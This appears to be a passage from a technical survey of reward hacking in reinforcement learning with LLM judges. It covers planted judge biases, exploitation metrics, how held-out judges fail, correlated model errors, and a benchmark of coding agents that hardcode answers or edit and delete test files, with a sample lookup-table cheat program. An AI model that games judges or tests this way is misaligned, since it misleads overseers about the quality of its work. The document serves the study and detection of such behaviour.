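In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known error to the training judge's score so that they could measure it. One judge graded each answer normally. A second judge, the same language model with different instructions, looked only for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The proxy score was the first judge's grade, plus 0.5 if the second judge found the feature. The average gap between the proxy score and the normal grade is therefore half the share of answers in which the second judge found the feature. Any errors in the first judge's grade are in both scores, so they don't affect the gap.

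They planted four biases, one at a time, on two sets of prompts, and the 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight cases. In all six, the proxy score kept rising while the normal grade fell or leveled off. The policy trained on medical prompts with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, down from 42.8 before training. An otherwise identical policy trained without the bonus scored 47.4.

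When exploitation began varied widely. On a set of instruction-following prompts, the policy began exploiting a preference for certain words at around step 116, a preference for a rigid format at step 301 and a preference for self-praise at step 478. Exploitation started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers early in training, probably because training reinforced it along with those answers. Seeing no divergence from a held-out judge after 100 steps is therefore weak evidence that exploitation won't begin in the next 400.

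The exact step at which two noisy curves separate is also hard to determine. Wang, Hao and colleagues smoothed the curves and marked the separation at the first step where both the gap between them and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers passed set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. For the rigid format, the 12 results ranged from step 301 to step 443, so the start was uncertain by more than 140 steps even though the bias was planted.

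### Three measures of disagreement

Yang and colleagues call their held-out judge the gold judge. The proxy-gold gap is the average proxy score minus the average score from that judge. The overclaim fraction is the share of all criteria that the training judge marks as met and the held-out judge rejects. The reverse error, where only the held-out judge accepts a criterion, is an underclaim. If every criterion counts equally,

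gap = overclaim fraction − underclaim fraction

At step 600 of an ordinary medical run, the training judge accepted 87.7% of criteria and the held-out judge accepted 48.7%, a gap of 39 points. The gap alone can't show whether the judges disagree mostly in one direction or often in both, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel. Here, almost all the disagreement came from the training judge being too lenient. Overclaims, which only the training judge accepted, made up 41.5% of the criteria, and underclaims, which only the held-out judge accepted, made up 2.5%.

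Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know what the policy was currently learning, which both of these measures mix with errors the training judge was already making at the start. Their exploitation rate counts only newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge marks as met at this checkpoint and didn't at the previous one:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

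The held-out judge is a panel of three members. The table below applies the formula to an invented rubric for the question about cooked rice.

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, previous checkpoint | Training judge, now | Panel members who accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a time limit | 5 | Met | Met | 3 |
| Says the rice must cool quickly | 3 | Not met | Met | 0 |
| Recommends a shallow container | 2 | Not met | Met | 3 |
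| Explains that reheating may not make old rice safe | 5 | Not met | Met | 1 |
| Describes signs of spoilage | 1 | Met | Met | 0 |
| Mentions freezing | 4 | Not met | Not met | 0 |

Three criteria are newly credited, with a total weight of 10. The whole panel rejects only the cooling criterion, which has a weight of 3, so the exploitation rate is 30%. The training judge is also wrong about signs of spoilage, but it made the same error at the previous checkpoint, so that criterion doesn't count. The reheating criterion doesn't count because one panel member accepts it. If a majority were enough to reject a criterion, the rate would be 80%. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds because they require the panel to be unanimous.

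The proxy score from the same table is 16/20, or 0.80. If the panel credits only the criteria that all three members accept, the panel score is 7/20, or 0.35, and the gap is 0.45. The training judge over-credits three of the six criteria.

The exploitation rate is unlikely to be zero even if the policy isn't exploiting anything, because an ordinary error by the training judge on an answer that varies between checkpoints also produces a false new credit. The trend over training is therefore more informative than the level.

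### A weak and a strong training judge

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much the training judge's accuracy matters by training the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in medicine and in science, once with a weak training judge and once with a strong one in each domain. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model with downloadable weights. All four runs used the same training settings. Every 25 steps, the training judge and the panel, made up of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts.

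Before training, the researchers had checked how often each candidate training judge agreed with the panel's majority on the starting policy's answers.

| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
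| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the proxy score rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then leveled off. By the end of the medical run, the whole panel rejected about two thirds of the weight the policy had newly gained. With the strong judge, the two scores rose together.

GPT-4o-mini had an exploitation rate of 65% in medicine despite 82.9% agreement, because the two figures measure different things. Agreement covers every criterion on the starting policy's answers, including the many easy ones. The exploitation rate covers only the criteria where the policy has just gained credit, and training steers the policy toward criteria where credit is easy to get. The previous section described the same problem with accuracy tests.

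With the strong judge, between 15% and 28% of new credit was still false by the panel's standard. But the rate didn't rise, so there is no sign that the policy was getting better at finding this judge's errors. The two medical runs also differed on HealthBench, which neither the training judges nor the panel graded.

A more capable policy didn't compensate for a weak judge, at least between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge, using policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both reached higher panel scores than the 7-billion-parameter policy, but in all three runs the exploitation rate started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

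### What the judges got wrong

Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 cases where the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote one sentence on why the training judge had failed. A smaller model then sorted the cases into three kinds.

- **Partial satisfaction (36.0%).** The criterion asks for several things and the judge accepts some of them. A rubric might ask the answer to state how long rice keeps and explain why, and the judge credits an answer that only gives the time limit.
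- **Treating the implicit as explicit (34.6%).** The judge credits something the answer never says, as with "store it properly" in the earlier rice example.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The answer is on the right topic but doesn't make the required claim. The criterion might ask for a fridge temperature below 5°C, and the judge accepts "keep it cold".

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors come from the general difficulty of checking rubrics, not from weaknesses particular to one model. That seems plausible, though both training judges and the model that diagnosed the errors are OpenAI models. The conclusion also suggests that a held-out judge could make the same kinds of errors, only less often.

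The judge's most common error in the study was accepting one required part and ignoring another (32.9% of cases). A developer could remove this error by splitting a criterion that asks for two things into two criteria. The other two kinds of error are harder to fix by rewriting criteria, because they depend on how literally the judge reads the answer.

### How far to trust the panel

The exploitation rate is only as accurate as the panel's verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on answers to 100 prompts per domain, using about 3,200 expert verdicts in each. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which balances false alarms against misses and averages the result over "met" and "not met". Perfect agreement would score 100.

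| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel verdict | 80.5 | 80.3 |

By this test, the panel is clearly better than the weak judge, which supports the main finding. But the strong training judge agrees with the experts about as well as the panel does, so when it credits a criterion that the panel rejects, there is little reason to assume the panel is right. Some of the 15–28% exploitation in the strong-judge runs may therefore be ordinary disagreement between comparable judges.

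The experts also graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from the policies in the experiment. The test shows that the panel can apply rubrics competently. The argument about constant bias also requires the panel's error rates to stay fixed as a policy trains against another judge, and the test doesn't show whether they do. Without the rubric, the same three models mostly preferred the untrained policy's answers even in the strong-judge medical run, a limitation that no accuracy test on individual criteria would detect.

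Agreement can be much lower on open-ended work. Goel and colleagues compared a jury of three frontier models with human experts on research plans and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge this noisy is of little use for deciding which of two plans is better, but its average over several hundred plans can still show a trend, as long as its errors aren't mostly in the same direction.

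### Why the better judge doesn't do the training

When a better judge is available, the main reason to train against a worse one is cost. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 12,519 prompts in each of five passes through the data, or about a million answers to grade. Checking 300 answers at each of 19 checkpoints means grading only 5,700.

Yang and colleagues list the prices of their two judges per million tokens (word fragments) as $0.15 to read and $0.60 to write for GPT-4o-mini, and $3 and $15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If grading one answer means reading 3,000 tokens and writing 1,500, grading a million answers would cost about $1,350 with the cheaper judge and $31,500 with the better one. Using the better judge for only the 5,700 evaluation answers would cost about $180.

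Still, the results with GPT-OSS-120B suggest that a better training judge is often worth paying for. It can limit reward hacking during the run, while a held-out judge can reveal hacking that has already happened. A developer who trains with the better judge then needs another one to hold out.

A developer training a frontier model may have no stronger model to use as a held-out judge, and Goel and colleagues point out that it would need human experts instead. Their own human study shows why it is hard to have experts judge every 20 steps. Three experts compared each of 100 pairs of plans, at 45 minutes per comparison, for a total of 225 hours. They could run the study only once, at the end.

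### What 300 prompts can resolve

The held-out score is an average over a sample of prompts, so it has a margin of error. Suppose scores for individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.25, a made-up but reasonable figure for rubric scores between 0 and 1. With 300 prompts, the 95% margin on one checkpoint's average is 1.96 × 0.25/√300, or about ±0.028.

Using the same prompts at two checkpoints gives a more precise estimate of the difference between their scores. With a fresh set of 300 prompts at each checkpoint, the margin on the difference would be ±0.040. With the same 300 prompts and a correlation of 0.7 between the scores at the two checkpoints, the margin would be ±0.022, because hard prompts lower both averages together.

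We can compare this with the panel's scores from the medical run with the weak judge.

| Training step | Panel's score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 |
| 100 | 0.332 |
| 200 | 0.365 |
| 250 | 0.379 |
| 300 | 0.369 |
| 350 | 0.379 |
| 400 | 0.365 |
| 450 | 0.360 |

The rise of 0.133 between steps 0 and 250 is far outside the margin, as is the contrast between a panel score that levels off and a proxy score that keeps climbing. But the drop of 0.019 between steps 350 and 450 is within the margin, and steps 250 and 350 are practically tied. With 300 prompts, a developer can tell that this policy has stopped improving but can't be sure that it is getting worse, or which checkpoint is best. Reducing the margin to ±0.01 would take about 1,440 prompts under the same assumptions, slightly more than the 1,391 that Mahmoud and colleagues had set aside.

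The exploitation rate is calculated from dozens of criteria per prompt, but the criteria for one prompt all concern the same answer, so they don't count as independent observations. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore estimated their error margins with a bootstrap that kept each prompt's criteria together. They repeatedly drew 300 prompts at random from the original 300, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the results each time.

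More prompts don't reduce the randomness of training. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so their margins don't account for how much a second run might have differed. Yang and colleagues ran one of their configurations twice, and late in training the held-out judge's average score was 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other. A difference of a few points between two training methods, each run once, is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The 26-point rise in the exploitation rate under the weak medical judge is much larger, and it recurred at all three policy sizes.

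## When the held-out judge makes the same mistakes

More prompts and repeated runs make a held-out score less noisy, but they don't correct for mistakes that the held-out judge shares with the training judge.

A simple model shows how much error can stay hidden. Suppose that quality and the judges' errors are normally distributed, that the errors don't depend on quality, and that the two judges' errors have the same variance and a correlation of ρ. In answers selected for a high proxy score, the held-out judge's average error is then ρ times the training judge's, so

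gap between the scores = (1 − ρ) × training judge's average error

In the earlier best-of-16 example, the selected answers had an average proxy score of 2.50, of which 1.25 was error. With ρ = 0.6, the held-out judge would give them an average of 2.00, and the gap would be only 0.50. With ρ = 1, there would be no gap.

Keeping a judge out of training doesn't make ρ small. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons both learn the labelers' biases. Two built on the same language model can share its leanings, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that these leanings survive training on identical preference data. One judge may have been trained on the other's outputs (distillation). Two unrelated judges can also follow the same rubric, and then both ignore whatever it leaves out. The two experiments below are examples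 of distillation and of a shared rubric.

### A training judge distilled from the gold judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as their gold judge. This OpenAI model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it scored answers to a wide range of prompts on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers then fine-tuned smaller judges on about 164,000 of these scored answers, starting from Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

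They trained two kinds of judge. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning and score. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the gold judge's, though this mainly reduced badly formatted output.

Reasoning and non-reasoning judges both agreed well with the gold judge on 738 test examples. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8, between the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, which scored 85.9 and 89.3. An ordinary accuracy test would have given little reason to expect very different results from the two kinds of judge.

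The researchers then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. During training, the gold judge graded the policies' answers to 1,000 test prompts. It served as a held-out judge because it had supplied data for the training judges but never directly provided rewards for training the policies.

This check worked with the non-reasoning judges. Most policies eventually got the maximum proxy score of 9, but by the end of training the gold score showed severe reward hacking at every judge size. Larger judges generally delayed the decline in gold score and led to a higher peak. The researchers also tried a KL penalty at four strengths with the largest judge, but none of them prevented the reward hacking.

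With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster. A developer who saw only the two curves would have concluded that training had gone very well.

But when Liu and colleagues read about 100 of the answers, they found that the Llama policy had stopped doing what users asked and was consistently filling its answers with text that misled the judge into giving high marks. The gold judge's instructions already said to give very low marks to answers written to win high ones. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this behavior, but the gold judge still missed it.

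The policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where a language model compares each answer with one from a baseline model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%).

### Leakage or a common weakness

One possible explanation for the gold judge's failure is leakage. The training judge learned from the gold judge's reasoning and may have picked up its weaknesses too, so a policy that learned to deceive the training judge could also deceive the gold judge. Another possible explanation is that many language models share the weakness, and the policy would have found it with any sufficiently good training judge.

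Liu and colleagues varied how the training judge learned, which helps to separate the two.

| Training judge | What it got from the gold judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | Scores | 87.8 | Exposed reward hacking |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | Scores and a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Exposed reward hacking |
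| 4B, reasoning | Scores | 85.1 | Exposed reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning | Scores | 86.0 | Exposed reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning | Scores and brief reasoning | 79.9 | Exposed reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning | Scores and medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but below the full-reasoning judges |
| 4B, reasoning | Scores and full reasoning | 85.9 | Rose throughout |
| 8B, reasoning | Scores and full reasoning | 89.3 | Rose throughout |

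The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than one point in their agreement with the gold judge, but the gold score revealed reward hacking only in policies trained on the judge that hadn't learned from the gold judge's reasoning. The non-reasoning judge with rubrics had the highest agreement of all, and the gold score still revealed reward hacking in the policies trained on it. So accuracy alone doesn't explain why the gold judge missed reward hacking. Access to its full reasoning seems to matter a great deal, which favors leakage as the explanation.

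The evidence isn't conclusive, though. Distillation may also have made the training judge harder to fool in simple ways, so a policy trained against it would have to find a deception that worked on strong judges in general. Results from a reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters fit both explanations. Policies trained on it still got worse by the gold score, though less severely than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size, and a model that small may be both a poor copy and easy to fool. Liu and colleagues distilled the training judge from gpt-oss-120b and also used gpt-oss-120b as the held-out judge. Distilling the training judge from another company's model, then checking whether gpt-oss-120b was still deceived, would separate the two explanations.

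The Arena-Hard result is the main evidence for a common weakness, because GPT-4.1 had no part in training any of the judges and did a different task on different prompts, comparing two answers instead of scoring one. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts, mostly software and mathematics, so the deception may work less well where there is a right answer. That score is still implausibly high, since Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 27.4% on those prompts and a 70-billion-parameter model from the same Llama generation scored 8.2%. Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama policy on a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. That policy learned to deceive GPT-4.1 too, and it scored 86.2% on the harder prompts, almost level with o3.

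However, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are both OpenAI models, so they may share training data or methods. Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other standard judge, would have been a better test of how general the weakness is, but the researchers used only GPT-4.1 because its versions are easier to reproduce. With the single-answer judges, the Llama policy did this well on the benchmark, but the two Qwen policies didn't.

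Both explanations could be true, since distillation could have passed on a weakness that gpt-oss-120b already shared with GPT-4.1. A developer can avoid leakage by choosing a held-out judge other than the model that supplied the training judge's reasoning. A shared weakness is harder to avoid, because another strong language model may have it too.

### What the rubric leaves out

Judges can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical policy trained with the strong judge, where the proxy score and the panel's score had risen together. The same panel of three frontier models compared the trained policy's answers to 500 prompts with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

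Both comparisons used the same models, so only the instructions can explain the reversal. In the comparison without rubrics, the panel rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the test with prompts from HealthBench.

| Quality | Change after training | Change on HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
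| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight is on things an answer should include. During training, the share of these criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria about avoiding errors and other faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Rubrics tend to favor inclusion because it is much easier to list facts an answer should mention than every way it could be wrong or bloated. HealthBench's rubrics are less one-sided, with 76% of the weight on inclusion, which may be why the decline was smaller on its prompts.

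A held-out judge that uses the same rubric can't detect this problem, however accurate it is. If the rubric in the cooked-rice example has no criterion against irrelevant advice, an answer that gives the time limit, explains the cooling and then adds four paragraphs about kitchen hygiene gets full marks from both judges, and both have applied the rubric correctly. Even a different rubric may not be enough. The same policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.316 during training, although physicians had written those rubrics separately.

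The comparison without rubrics has its own bias, against long answers. The judges were told to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. The scale for factual correctness was also based on the number of false claims, from 7 for none to 1 for five or more. Long answers do worse on that scale even if they are no less reliable sentence by sentence. Mahmoud and colleagues found some evidence of this. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01).

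So the loss of factual correctness may partly result from how the judges measured it. The loss of conciseness is too large to explain this way, and all three panel members separately preferred the original model overall. But no people compared the two sets of answers, and some patients might prefer the longer ones. The finding is strong evidence that the rubric score and general quality had diverged, but weaker evidence that the policy had become worse.

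A more accurate training judge reduced the problem but did not remove it. Overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4 without rubrics, fell by 2.26 points in the medical run with the weak judge and by 0.95 points with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31 points. Even in the strong-judge science run, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting point.

### How often different models make the same error

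Most held-out judges come from a different company than the training judge, on the assumption that their errors will differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Using published answers to multiple-choice questions, they counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. Picking wrong answers at random would have produced 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so any competent models will agree to some extent. But a policy can learn to give those tempting answers, so shared errors weaken a held-out check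 largely regardless of why the models agree.

Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models. Accuracy mattered more on the first leaderboard. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, and sharing a company raises this to 62%. Two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on 74%. On the second leaderboard, which covers open models with many close relatives, a shared company and architecture added about 14 points, while higher accuracy added only about 5. A developer who replaces a weak held-out judge with a strong one therefore gets fewer errors, but other strong models are more likely to make the errors that remain.

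Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a formula that allows for accuracy, because two good models agree often just by being right:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would choose the same option. If two models are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions, by chance they would both be right on 64% of questions and pick the same wrong option on 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 / 3), so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also captures options that a model nearly chose.

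Goel, Strüber and colleagues then had nine judges mark other models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions as right or wrong, with no answer key. The judges consistently passed more answers from models that resembled them. Across the models each judge marked, the correlation between similarity and the share of answers passed averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because better models pass more often and also resemble good judges more closely. With accuracy held constant, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were all statistically significant.

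This bias can reverse a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. A held-out judge should therefore be unrelated to both the policy and the training judge.

The held-out judge should also be unrelated to whatever model wrote the policy's training examples. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of one small model on answers from either GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash, then had various judges compare the copies. They measured how far a copy's win rate from the judge related to its teacher exceeded its average win rate from both judges, as a percentage of that average. If the related judge gives it 60% and the other gives it 40%, the excess is 20%. The excess averaged 23.6%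 when the judge was the teacher itself, 8.9% when it was a model from the same series, and 2.8% when it was from an older series by the same company. The older judges were also weaker, which may account for some of the drop. A close relationship doesn't always produce a bias, since there was almost none when the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. If the trend has continued since early 2025, using a judge from a different company removes less shared error now than these figures suggest. But both studies of similarity used mostly multiple-choice questions, so similarity on long written answers could be higher or lower.

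### Ranking held-out judges by independence

The table ranks possible held-out judges roughly from least to most independent of the training judge.

| What differs from the training judge | Errors this removes | Errors that can remain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Accidents of one training run | Biases in the data and the base model | Training another reward model |
| Half of the preference data | Quirks of particular comparisons | Labelers' common biases, the base model's leanings | Fewer comparisons for each judge |
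| Model family | Leanings of one base model or developer | Errors common to language models, gaps in the rubric | Fees, or computers to run a second model |
| Form of the question | Gaps in one rubric or set of instructions | Errors the judge makes under any instructions | More grading, and new wording with its own slant |
| Exact check | Errors of judgment by any model | Anything the check doesn't cover | Writing the check, where the task allows one |
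| People | Errors specific to language models | Human biases, lack of time or expertise | Too slow and expensive for every checkpoint |

A judge trained with a different seed or data split mainly helps detect the random part of a reward model's error. In the earlier example with 300,000 comparisons, the scaling law from Aouad and colleagues implies that halving the data lowers the best attainable quality by only about 4%. Bai and colleagues did detect reward hacking with a data split, so even a closely related judge can be worth having, although it can't show that hacking is absent.

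Changing the model family removes more, but Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that a lot remains. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labeled. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. By a standard formula, nine judges with that correlation carry as much information as

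9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected from independent judges. Kohli deliberately included many ambiguous items, but item difficulty explained only a small part of the overlap. If 0.39 also held for a training judge and a held-out judge, the formula at the start of this section would put the hidden part of the training judge's error at 39%. It could easily be higher on answers that a policy has optimized against one of them.

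Changing the form of the question helps when the original question was incomplete, and it takes little compute. Asking three judges to compare 300 pairs of answers without a rubric, in both orders, takes 1,800 gradings per checkpoint. For rubric training, this is arguably the most useful check in the table relative to its compute, because it revealed a problem in the medical run that judges from three other model families had missed while using the rubric. But it doesn't replace a change of model family, which helps when the original judge misreads answers. The comparison format in Arena-Hard differed from the scoring that Liu and colleagues used in training, and GPT-4.1 still misjudged the answers.

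Even if only some prompts allow exact checks, a developer can use them to test the held-out judge by mixing mathematics problems with known answers into the evaluation set. If the judge marks a growing share of the answers correct while the share that is actually correct falls, it has the same blind spot as the training judge on those problems. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known answers. However, Li and colleagues found the least bias on questions with definite answers and more on writing, so a judge that passes the test on mathematics may still be unreliable on essays.

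People come last in the table because their errors overlap least with those of language models. Their errors also overlap less with one another's than models' errors do. By Kohli's measure, human annotators on the same items were worth 5.8 independent votes. People aren't fully independent of a training judge that learned from human comparisons, since quick human ratings may contain the same biases the judge learned. Experts with time to check the facts are better but cost much more.

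Some of this benefit takes little effort to get. If a deceptive pattern appears in a share q of the policy's answers, someone who reads n random answers will see it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. For a pattern in 10% of answers, reading 30 gives a 96% chance of catching it, provided the reader recognizes it. Reading even a few of the Llama policy's late answers would have exposed a failure that neither gpt-oss-120b nor GPT-4.1 detected.

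## Hidden tests as held-out graders for code

Developers usually grade a program with a set of tests, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. They can let the model read some of these tests while it works and hide the rest until it has finished. The visible tests then serve as the training judge and the hidden tests as the held-out judge. A test can't misread an answer the way a language model can, but tests cover only some inputs, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong on others.

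### A small example

Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list. In the three visible tests, [3, 1, 2] should give 2, [9, 4] should give 4, and [6, 8, 5, 7] should give 7. A model that has read them could submit this:

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    known = {(3, 1, 2): 2, (9, 4): 4, (6, 8, 5, 7): 7}
    return known.get(tuple(numbers), 0)
```

The program looks up its input in a list of known answers and returns 0 for anything else. It passes every visible test but can't solve the problem for any new input. The table shows how it and three other programs do on two hidden tests.

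| Program | Visible tests passed | Output for [4, 9, 6] (should be 6) | Output for [5, 5, 4] (should be 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the known answers | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sorts the list and takes the second number from the top | 3 of 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Returns the last number in the list | 3 of 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Removes repeats, sorts, and takes the second number from the top | 3 of 3 | 6 | 4 |

The hidden tests expose the lookup program and pass the correct one, but their results are misleading for the other two. The program that sorts without removing repeats is a real attempt at the task with a bug, yet it passes all the visible tests and fails a hidden one, just as a hack would. The program that returns the last number is useless, but it passes everything because the second-largest number comes last in all five tests. It would have failed a hidden test with [7, 2, 5, 1].

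### Coding agents with editable tests

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) found both kinds of error when they tested real coding agents in *EvilGenie*. Their benchmark, first published in November 2025, uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a public collection of programming contest problems. The agent has ten minutes in a folder containing the problem, a file for its solution, the visible tests and the script that runs them. It can edit or delete any of these files. The researchers held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and didn't tell the agents that these tests existed.

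Nine of the problems are ambiguous, meaning their tests contain a mistake or accept only one of several valid answers. One problem asks for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but for one input the tests accept only (20250126, 1), which a program that solves the problem as stated has almost no chance of returning.

The main experiment covered OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three detectors looked for hacks:

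- The hidden tests flagged any solution that passed all the visible tests and failed at least one hidden test.
- A file check flagged any change to the test files, including deletion.
- A language model judge read the problem and the final program, and classified the program as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt.

People then reviewed the flagged solutions. Gabor and colleagues count hardcoded answers and tampering with the tests as reward hacking. They keep a separate category for heuristic solutions, which take a shortcut that works on many inputs but not all. Some solved small inputs by brute force and returned 0 for every large one. The table gives the results for the 145 unambiguous problems.

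| Agent | Honest and right | Honest but wrong | Heuristic | Hardcoded answers | Edited the tests | Deleted the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 77.2% | 21.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Code | 42.1% | 35.2% | 20.7% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini CLI | 58.6% | 37.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 3.4% |

Hardcoding was far more common on the nine ambiguous problems, where Codex did it four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice.

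The researchers also ran ten models in a common open-source framework, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-v4 Pro, using only the judge and the file check. They found no clear trend over time across developers. Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less with each generation, but they also solved more problems honestly, so the hacking may have moved to harder tasks.

### What each detector caught and missed

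On the unambiguous problems, the hidden tests flagged nine solutions by the three commercial agents. Two had hardcoded answers, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts. Each honest attempt failed just one hidden test, three because the program was too slow and one because it missed an unusual case. A developer who treated every flag as a hack would have been wrong almost half the time.

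The hidden tests missed three heuristic solutions by Claude Code, which passed every visible and hidden test. The test cases were poorly distributed and included no inputs on which the shortcut failed. Two of Claude Code's three hardcoded solutions also went unflagged, because the rule only flags solutions that pass every visible test and these two failed some visible tests as well as hidden ones. Excluding such solutions undercounts how often a model tries to cheat, but this matters less in training if a program must pass every visible test to earn a reward.

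The file check flagged only Gemini CLI. In one case the agent had edited the test script and removed its time limit, and in five it had deleted the test files after passing the tests, apparently as routine cleanup. All six programs were correct. The check found behavior a developer would want to know about, but it can't detect a hack contained in the solution itself.

The researchers tried seven language models as the judge. On the solutions by Codex and Claude Code to unambiguous problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors. GPT-5 also missed no known case, but it wrongly flagged a legitimate program with an adjustable parameter. It also caught the three heuristics that had passed every test. On the ambiguous problems, GPT-5 made two false alarms and two misses. Both misses involved a problem with a wrong test, where the agent had deliberately added code to produce the wrong answer.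 The judge couldn't see the tests, so the extra code could have looked like an honest mistake.

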